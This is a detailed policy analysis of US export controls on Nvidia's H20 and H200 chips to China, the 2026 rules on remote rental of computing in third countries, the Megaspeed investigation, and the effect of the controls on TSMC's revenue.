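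### Presumption of denial, 2022 to 2025

BIS applied a presumption of denial to these chips from October 2022. A few weeks earlier, the government had told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the A100 and H100 to China, which put about $400 million of one quarter's expected Chinese sales at risk. The government let Nvidia continue developing the H100 and, for a year, send orders through its logistics centre in Hong Kong. These permissions protected Nvidia's supply chain but did not cover sales to Chinese customers. In February 2024 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the company had received no licences to ship restricted products to China and had begun shipping alternatives that didn't need a licence.

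A presumption of denial also discourages companies from applying. When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed the policy in January 2026, it expected 100 more applications a year because applicants would have a reasonable chance of approval. Under Biden, the presumption left Chinese companies with chips that Nvidia had designed to stay below the thresholds, such as the H20.

### The H20 and the 15% share

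On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it now needed a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

The administration reversed course about three months later. In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal for Chinese rare earth magnets. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He said he had first asked for 20%. Gordon (2025), writing in Fortune, calls the arrangement unprecedented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it as a model for other industries.

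The government never put the arrangement into a regulation, as Kress noted on an earnings call reported by Fortune (2025) at the end of August. Fortune dates the first licences to July, but Nvidia's filings give August. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20s under these licences, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual filing for the year to January 2026. A 15% share of that would be $9 million.

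### An order for 300,000 chips

Nvidia has to order wafers from TSMC, and memory from other suppliers, long before it delivers the finished chips. It states in its annual filing that lead times for some products have exceeded twelve months and that it may place orders it cannot cancel. When the April letter arrived, Nvidia was therefore left with a stock of H20s and with parts it had committed to buy. Few customers outside China wanted the H20, because they could buy faster chips.

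Nvidia first estimated the cost at up to $5.5 billion but took a charge of $4.5 billion, because it was able to reuse some of the materials. It sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter to 27 July, but sold about $650 million of them elsewhere, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge (Nvidia, 2025).

The July reversal led to a new order. Reuters reported late that month that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, on top of a stock of 600,000 to 700,000. TSMC could not resume deliveries quickly. According to The Information, a technology publication, it had moved its H20 lines to other products, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that making chips from scratch could take nine months.

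This time the obstacle came from Beijing, where China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia (2026) links these suspicions to American bills that would require special features in its chips, and says that the H20 has no built-in vulnerabilities. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had also been offended by Lutnick's remark that the United States did not sell China its best chips, or even its third-best.

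In late August Reuters and The Information reported that Nvidia had told its packaging and memory suppliers to stop work on the H20. The restart had lasted about a month. Nvidia has not disclosed how many of the 300,000 chips TSMC completed or what it paid for them. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, H20 sales for the quarter were about $50 million and the large orders never came.

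The two reversals had different causes, but both times Nvidia had to commit to production before it knew whether either government would allow the sale.

### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The offer excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors.

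BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Its rule moves certain applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so an exporter that satisfies every condition can still receive a refusal. These are the conditions:

| Subject | What the exporter must show or certify |
|---|---|
| Performance | TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, with an explanation of any change in specifications since launch |
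| Availability | The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule |
| US supply | Exports will not delay any US customer's order for the exporter's advanced-node chips |
| Foundry capacity | Production for China will not divert capacity from similar or more advanced chips for US users |
| Volume | Exports to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to US users |
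| Use | No military, military-intelligence or weapons of mass destruction use, and no access for listed organisations, even remotely |
| Buyer's security | The buyer has described its physical security and its checks on its own customers |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers from China, Russia and six other places |
| Testing | An independent laboratory in the United States will check every shipment before export |

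The availability condition prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip just inside the limits, as it did with the H20. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory. BIS can therefore quickly interrupt sales without changing the rule.

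The volume condition caps a chip's exports to China at 50% of the volume shipped to US customers. If Nvidia has shipped 900,000 H200s to US customers, it can export up to 450,000 to China, which leaves the United States with two-thirds of the combined supply. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's client note, describes the condition more loosely, as keeping at least half of a product's supply in the United States. BIS counts everything sent to US customers from the chip's first US shipment to the day of the application, so an older chip with a long sales history has a larger allowance than a new one.

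The preamble describes BIS's cap in terms of the quantity of the product shipped, while the regulation itself uses total TPP. The two measures are equivalent for a single model with fixed specifications.

The conditions on cloud providers also cover the AI models that customers train on the chips. A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer the weights of such a model (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to users not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition could stop it from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s. BIS would find it very hard to check which chips a company had used to train a particular model.

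Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify for the easier policy. BIS would still apply the presumption of denial if Nvidia shipped an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, or sold one to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore. The Singapore result is strange if the aim is to keep computing power from the Chinese armed forces, since American officials could inspect a data centre there more easily than one in China.

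### Certifying TSMC's capacity

To sign the foundry certificate, Nvidia must show that TSMC would not otherwise have used the same capacity to make similar or better chips for American users.

This is difficult for the H200 because TSMC makes both it and Nvidia's Blackwell processors on closely related 4 nm processes. A wafer holds about 60 H200 dies. A Blackwell processor needs two dies of roughly the same size, so the wafers for 100,000 H200s could instead produce around 50,000 Blackwells, before allowing for defects. Nvidia would have to show that those wafers would not have produced Blackwells for American customers. It could do so if it already had enough wafers for its American orders, or if something else, such as a memory shortage, was limiting Blackwell production.

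The condition also applies to capacity that other chip designers might have used. BIS refers to "global foundry capacity" and to American users in general, so a wafer that TSMC would otherwise have sold to AMD counts. Nvidia knows its own bookings but not those of its competitors, which TSMC has good reason to keep confidential. Morgan Lewis expects exporters to need written assurances or analyses, and suggests that they keep production forecasts and records of their manufacturers' capacity use. Exporters could also schedule American orders first or use spare capacity for China.

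Spare capacity was scarce in 2026. TSMC's 5/4 nm lines were full in the second quarter, and Nvidia told investors in August that it was short of supply for its current systems. Yet BIS had been granting H200 licences since February. Existing stock may partly explain the licences, because selling finished chips uses no additional foundry capacity. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock and Chinese orders for more than two million, and had approached TSMC about making more. The certificate would be much harder to justify for new production than for chips already in stock.

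The condition on US supply covers any delay to American orders, whatever its cause. Nvidia would therefore breach it if using scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for China's H200s delayed American orders for Blackwells. Diverting HBM from SK Hynix and Micron would not breach the separate foundry condition, because neither company is a foundry.

In October 2025, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill had included a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Congress left it out of the final law. Nvidia described the act as a risk to its business and said it could also have let private parties overturn licensing decisions. Under the January rule, BIS decides whether to accept an exporter's evidence, and American companies waiting for chips have no formal role.

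### The 25% tariff

Under the January rule, an H200 that TSMC has made and packaged in Taiwan must go to the United States for laboratory testing before it can go to China. The chip incurs a 25% tariff when it arrives in the United States.

Trump imposed a tariff on a narrow group of chips in the H200's class on 14 January 2026, the day before BIS's rule took effect. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Importers don't pay the tariff on chips for American data centres, start-ups, research, public agencies or several other domestic uses, so in practice it falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States to other countries. According to Morgan Lewis, Trump tied it to his earlier promise that the government would receive 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China.

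At the price of about $27,000 that Reuters reported in December 2025, the tariff would be as much as $6,750 per chip. It could be less, because it is based on the value Nvidia declares at customs, which may be lower than the price the Chinese buyer pays. Nvidia said in August that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers and did not expect to.

The 15% arrangement had a weak legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any US state. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour maintenance charge on exporters because it was based on the value of their cargo rather than their use of the harbours. A charge based on a percentage of revenue has the same defect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also prohibits BIS from charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

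The government could reply that H20s shipped from Taiwan to China are not exported from an American state, so the constitutional ban on export taxes does not cover them. That may be right, but the ban on licence fees would still apply. The government could also argue that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, but this is less convincing because they needed its permission to make the sales. Nvidia warned investors in August 2025 that a revenue share could expose it to litigation. But Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, since they might lose their licences, and other plaintiffs would struggle to show that the arrangement had harmed them.

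The tariff has a firmer basis in statute, since Section 232 covers imports and the Supreme Court upheld fees on imported oil under it in 1976. The government normally refunds most of the duty on goods that an importer later re-exports, but recent Section 232 tariffs have generally excluded such refunds. The constitutional problem is more serious than it was for the H20, because the H200s actually leave from an American state. A court might conclude that a charge on chips that leave the country, but not on those that stay, is in effect a tax on exports. Nobody appears to have brought such a case.

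### What reached China

BIS granted the first H200 licence in February 2026, for small amounts and specific customers. By May it had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips.

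Few of these chips were exported in the first half of the year. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He was including exports to Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Nvidia blamed the Chinese government for restricting the sales and took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 inventory and purchase commitments.

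Beijing held back partly because it wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology and support its own chipmakers. It had also used Nvidia's compliance with the US controls against the company. In September 2025 China's competition regulator issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them the weaker products that US law required. The regulator said this broke the terms on which it had approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

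But Chinese companies needed the chips, and Beijing seems to have settled on rationing them. The Information reported in July 2026 that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training AI models. The officials wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese processors where possible. Total approvals could be fewer than 200,000 chips. In August James reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. A buyer could meet that condition by keeping its chips in Hong Kong, which the January rule still covers because US rules treat it as part of China.

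Nvidia's shipments of Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H20 and H200) to China were worth less than $0.9 billion in the quarter to 26 July, under 1% of its data-centre revenue. Licensed sales reached $2.4 billion in the next quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), or about 2% of that quarter's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s.

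This is hard to reconcile with a Reuters report of 6 November, in which two people familiar with the matter said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost only $4,000. Nvidia may still own most of the chips and not yet count them as sold, or they may have come through other sellers. The estimate of 600,000 may also be too high. If Nvidia exported all 600,000 under the January rule, it would have had to ship at least 1.2 million to American users to stay within the cap.

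Reported deliveries to the mainland are much smaller. One of Reuters' sources said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Others said small quantities had arrived through intermediaries. Prices suggest that Chinese companies wanted far more. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

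On 17 November Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. If hundreds of thousands of H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies were ordering a weaker Nvidia product that complied with the export rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is more than fourteen times the value of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its best quarter under the H200 programme. However, Nvidia still has to deliver the cards, and the Chinese government could block them too.

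## Chips and rented computing in third countries

A Chinese company that cannot get an H200 delivered to Shanghai can try to buy one through a foreign company that hides the final destination, or rent one over the internet from a data centre abroad. Such purchases are smuggling and were illegal throughout the period, but renting was generally legal until November 2026.

### Resale and rental

Resale usually starts with an ordinary export. A company in Malaysia, for example, orders servers and declares it will use them there, and then someone ships them on to China. Until November 2026 the seller normally needed no US licence for the first shipment, so BIS often had no application to examine. The onward shipment does need a licence, and US prosecutors have brought cases over such shipments. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen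 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

Rented chips stay in the country where they are installed. Engineers in Beijing send their data to a data centre in Indonesia, train a model there and download the result. The distance hardly slows them down, because most of the data traffic during training is between chips in the same building.

The EAR did not cover rented computing because they control goods, software and technology, and BIS did not regard computing power as any of these. BIS said so in advisory opinions in January 2009 and 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies used this gap. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* gives the example of INF Tech, which rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in an Indonesian data centre.

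### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to deal with resale by limiting how many chips most countries could receive. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced AI chips everywhere and then divided the world into three groups:

| Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and Britain | No quota for companies headquartered there or in the United States |
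| Most others, including Singapore, India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | Quotas |
| Macau and the D:5 countries, including China | Applications refused |

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) calls this a global rationing regime and compares it to the one the Allied Powers set up in the First World War. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded when the rule came out, discusses the tiers and the checks meant to stop smuggling.

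BIS set the quotas in TPP. A country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A company could also order up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without the order counting against its country's quota.

Larger projects needed "validated end user" status, which BIS would grant only to companies that met its security standards. A local company with this status could install the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027. Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could apply for a broader version that covered all their data centres outside the D:5 countries and Macau. Those approved had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group. American companies also had to keep at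 least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

A quota limits smuggling even if BIS fails to spot the smugglers. If a country can import only 50,000 chips, no more than 50,000 can be smuggled out of it. The allowance for small orders weakened this limit, because a smuggler could set up several companies and have each order 1,700 H100s.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful AI models. Otherwise, a company could train a model on chips it was allowed to have and send the finished model to China. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including some trained abroad on American chips. It excluded models whose weights anyone could download, because a licence requirement could not restrict access to weights that were already public.

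### Objections to the quotas

Governments in the middle group objected to being there. The rule put ten of the European Union's 27 members among the partners and left out the rest, although goods move freely within the bloc. The European Commission argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Microsoft, which had data centres in many of the affected countries, asked the Trump administration to drop the quotas for allies such as Poland and Switzerland.

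Nvidia and others argued that customers who could not get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. This was not a serious danger in 2025, because China could not make enough AI chips for its own companies. The argument was stronger for the long term, because a government planning data centres for the 2030s has a reason to look for another supplier if Washington can cap its imports at any time.

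The rule was also very complicated. A distributor had to know where the customer was headquartered, what its status was, how much of the country's quota remained and the TPP of everything the customer had already ordered that year. Most of this work fell on companies that had no connection with China. But simpler rules that depend on the customer's honesty are easier to cheat, so abandoning quotas meant BIS would have to get better at checking customers.

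### Shelved but still in the regulations

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and both Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted far more chips than the basic quota allowed. BIS promised a replacement, but Morrison Foerster points out that it had not fully worked out what the replacement would be.

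The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the EAR, so a company that sent H100s to India without a licence was relying on the government's promise not to enforce it. The risk was small because the government would have struggled to justify a prosecution in court.

Exporters had more trouble with the Diffusion Rule's exceptions. For example, advanced chip exports to Saudi Arabia had required licences before the rule, so a company with a small order for Riyadh might reasonably have asked whether it could still use the small-order allowance.

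BIS removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights. However, the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

### Chinese companies abroad

The uncertainty also affected the headquarters test, because the Diffusion Rule had moved that test to a different part of the EAR. If BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, a Chinese company could argue that its Malaysian subsidiary was free to buy H200s.

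BIS rejected that reading in its guidance of 31 May 2026. It presented the guidance as a confirmation of existing law, so anyone who had sold chips on the basis of that reading in the previous year might have violated it.

The guidance clarified who could buy chips but did not stop rentals. A Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia could buy servers that a Chinese subsidiary could not, then rent all of them to that subsidiary. Chinese companies had more reason to rent once BIS closed off purchases.

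The test can also miss companies that are partly Chinese-owned. A Chinese company may hold a large minority stake in a data-centre operator whose headquarters and ultimate parent are outside China. BIS has a separate rule on affiliates of listed organisations, but it does not cover minority stakes and is suspended until 10 January 2027 under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

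### The licence for data centres

Congress had begun to work on rented computing before BIS did. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22. The bill would extend the legal definition of an export to include remote access, so cloud companies would have to verify their customers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). BIS relaxed its policy on H200 sales to China in the same month. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the combination as sending mixed signals.

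BIS's November 2026 rule relies on existing law. Unlike the bill, it controls the chips in the data centre and does not treat renting them as an export. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case.

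An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

The H200 gives the same result. About 330 of Nvidia's B200s, Blackwell processors with a TPP of about 36,000 each, would reach the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would total about seven times the threshold.

A company can do useful work below this limit. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. That would take about five months on 758 chips, compared with less than two on the 2,048 that DeepSeek used. But V3 came out in December 2024, and training a model at the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take 758 H100s more than ten years, assuming they ran at 40% of their peak speed.

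The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. For example, an operator might rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers at a site in Malaysia and another 500 at a site in Indonesia. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence.

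A Chinese company could instead rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the four groups of chips could not exchange results quickly enough. It would work well for running a finished model, since each user's request can go to a different site. The limit is therefore better suited to restricting training, although BIS says it is also concerned about the running of advanced models.

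It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. If two unrelated customers rent 400 H100s each, their combined computing power exceeds the limit even though each customer's share is well below it, so a cautious operator would count them together.

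### Chips already in place

Many of the chips that Chinese companies rent were in foreign data centres before the rule appeared. BIS can still regulate them because the EAR treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. If a data centre in Thailand bought its servers for local customers and later decides to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba, it needs a licence even though nobody has moved or sold anything. It needs one even if it had no part in the original export. The requirement also covers foreign-made servers in which American parts make up only a small share of the value, although many other goods with such a small share are exempt.

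Data centres that were already over the limit with Chinese customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) applies the 90 days to the whole rule, but the rest took effect on 19 November 2026.

An operator that carries on without a licence may "face future export restrictions". This is an unusual threat for a regulation, since breaking the EAR normally leads to a penalty. BIS may have chosen it because its legal power to prohibit the original rentals retrospectively was doubtful. Wiley Rein consider that US export controls did not bar the rentals before November, while Morrison Foerster say the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. The threat may deter an operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of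 chips as effectively as a fine would.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos for a social network or products for an online shop. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. Garekar gives TikTok's local operations as an example. The exemption covers a large and mostly harmless use of AI chips, but the same chips can train language models, and an inspector could not tell by looking at the servers which use they were being put to.

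BIS also seems not to have restricted rentals inside the United States. The rule covers exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't apply to a server that an American company buys and installs in Virginia. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May that if only foreign rentals became harder, Chinese companies would have a reason to rent from American data centres. The House bill would cover both foreign and domestic rentals. The US government can at least investigate American data centres more easily than foreign ones.

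### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, don't need this licence as long as the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without one, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor building there has to apply. Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier environment. The exemption doesn't cover the control on rentals, so Microsoft would still need a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies from its Malaysian site.

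This preference for American cloud companies is practical, because BIS can demand their records and punish them in the United States. It also gives them a commercial advantage regardless of how carefully a competitor checks its customers. The Diffusion Rule favoured American companies too, but it allowed companies from Japan and other partners to apply for similar treatment and limited how much any company could build in one country. The November rule has no quotas, so an American company can build as much as it likes in Malaysia.

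### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a cloud company headquartered in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips and has data centres in South-East Asia. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated where the chips went, but neither country has announced a finding that Megaspeed sent any to China.

According to the Commerce and Justice Departments, the Commerce Department began investigating possible export violations in 2024. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. BIS agents then visited Megaspeed in Singapore with local officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

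The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes Singapore's own inquiry, which police and customs opened in February 2025 into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them elsewhere. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive until 2025, had committed an offence over the declarations, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. The inquiry into the company and six other people continues.

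The two governments had not worked closely together. The ministry says it was four months into its own inquiry when it first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS visit. It also says that Supermicro, an American server maker whose records the police wanted, gave limited cooperation, and that the Justice Department and the FBI provided little help despite repeated requests.

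Press reports go further than the official statements. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) cites an allegation that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The first figure covers chips allegedly passed to Chinese firms and the second covers deals with Nvidia, so they don't confirm each other. Ang also reports that Indonesian officials who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary found unused server racks without their processors. That would show the chips were not there on the day of the raid, but not where they were.

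Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. It described its business as "legitimate and lawful" on 15 November, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

The case became widely known on 8 November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, and BIS released the new rule a few days later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the affair. The publicity probably affected the release date more than the decision to issue the rule. Officials could hardly have written its 132 pages in a week, and in August Gear Live had already discussed reports of a planned remote-access rule. Morrison Foerster mentions that Congress was expected to ask close questions, which would have given the administration a good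 reason to publish what it had.

If the alleged diversion took place, the control on rentals would not have prevented it, because sending the chips to China was already illegal. The licence for the five countries is more relevant, because BIS could have examined Megaspeed's ownership and plans before Nvidia's suppliers shipped the servers.

### Governments and operators respond

Singapore has been careful to sound cooperative. Its ministries said they did not condone companies using Singapore to get round other countries' laws. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, told an audience in San Francisco that the government wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on how companies were using chips, but he also said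 that Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls.

This limits what Singapore can do about smugglers who fill in the forms truthfully. Between February 2025 and July 2026, its prosecutors charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud by false representation in buying servers. Like the Taiwanese prosecutors who detained suspected smugglers in May 2026, they needed a false statement in order to act.

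American officials seem satisfied so far. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation on 1 December and said the United States wanted the country to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). He did not announce an exemption.

The other South-East Asian governments also avoided a public quarrel. Ang reports that Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia was asking its industry about the likely effect on investment. Three days before the announcement, Malaysia had said it was checking whether companies had re-exported imported chips lawfully. These governments have an incentive to cooperate because BIS has threatened countries that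 tolerate evasion with trade measures and a lower status under its export rules.

Data-centre companies have said less. Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American operator Digital Realty, said the rule was still interim. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said on 27 November that the government had not confirmed whether Nvidia had stopped shipping servers there. Garekar warned that the rule could end the region's data-centre boom. That seems overstated, because American cloud companies remain free to keep building. Local operators that rely on Chinese customers have much more to lose.

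### Whether BIS can detect remote use

Operators know how much computing power they rent out, because they bill for it, but they may not know who is using it. Gear Live asks how a data centre operator in Thailand is supposed to recognise a Chinese company when the customer on the contract is an intermediary in Singapore. The rule requires operators to look into direct and indirect ownership, but a Singaporean-owned intermediary can still pass its access on to a Chinese company.

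The operator may still notice warning signs, such as a new company with no products that wants 2,000 processors for a year, or payments from an unexplained source in Hong Kong. Ignoring these signs is risky because of how the EAR defines knowledge. The operator will find it harder to examine the work itself, because customers who rent whole servers often encrypt their data. These customers can also route their connections through another country.

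BIS has even less information than the operator. It traditionally checks a data centre by visiting the site and counting the chips. Inspectors might find an empty rack this way, but they would not learn that a user in Shanghai was logged in to correctly declared H200s. BIS also has few people to send. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia.

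Technical checks on location have the same limitation. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the delay before the reply sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a signal between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres apart, takes at least 25 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within five milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen. These checks could make resale much harder, but they would not prevent remote rental, because a rented chip stays where its owner says it is.

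BIS is more likely to find large rentals than small ones. A Chinese company that wants tens of thousands of chips needs a big operator, a long contract, a bank and a lot of electricity, so many people know about the deal and some may talk. An operator that wants more chips from Nvidia also has a lot to lose. A start-up that rents 1,000 H100s through an intermediary is over the limit too, but it leaves far fewer traces, and BIS may never hear of it.

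## What the controls did to TSMC's business

TSMC has lost orders from China because of US export controls, but it has still grown. Its revenue in US dollars was three and a half times as high in 2025 as in 2019, and its sales to Chinese customers were higher than before the first restrictions on Huawei. China's share of revenue fell by more than half because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

The table's figures come from TSMC's annual and quarterly reports, and the last column is revenue multiplied by China's share. High-performance computing (HPC) is TSMC's category for chips in servers, PCs, tablets, game consoles and base stations, so it includes more than AI processors.

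| Period | Revenue (US$ billion) | China | North America | HPC | Revenue from China (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 34.6 | 20% | 60% | 30% | 6.9 |
| 2020 | 45.5 | 17% | 62% | 33% | 7.7 |
| 2022 | 75.9 | 11% | 68% | 41% | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 90.1 | 11% | 70% | 51% | 9.9 |
| 2025 | 122.4 | 9% | 75% | 58% | 11.0 |
| Q4 2025 | 33.7 | 9% | 74% | 55% | 3.0 |
| Q3 2026 | 46.7 | – | – | 68% | – |

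The regional shares for the end of 2025 come from TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), and the revenue for the third quarter of 2026 comes from *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026). TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, gave the HPC share but no regional shares in his prepared remarks on that quarter, according to the transcript 张 published in *台积电法说会*.

TSMC assigns revenue mainly by the country where the customer has its headquarters. An H20 chip that Nvidia sold to Alibaba therefore counts as North American revenue, and a Chinese design that reaches TSMC through a Taiwanese design-service company may count as Taiwanese. Reported China revenue measures TSMC's business with Chinese chip designers, the business that most of the foundry rules restrict, but it is a poor measure of how many TSMC chips end up in China.

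### The loss of Huawei

TSMC does not name its customers in its accounts, but analysts generally identified its second-largest customer in 2019 and 2020 as Huawei. That customer accounted for 14% of revenue in 2019, or about $4.8 billion. Although TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September 2020, the customer still accounted for 12% of that year's revenue, or about $5.5 billion, as Huawei stockpiled chips before the deadline.

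TSMC lost three and a half months of Huawei's business in 2020. That business would have been worth $1.4 billion (3% of TSMC's 2020 revenue) at the 2019 rate of sales, or $2.3 billion (5%) at the faster rate of early 2020. Over a full year, the loss would have been between $4.8 billion and $7.7 billion at those rates.

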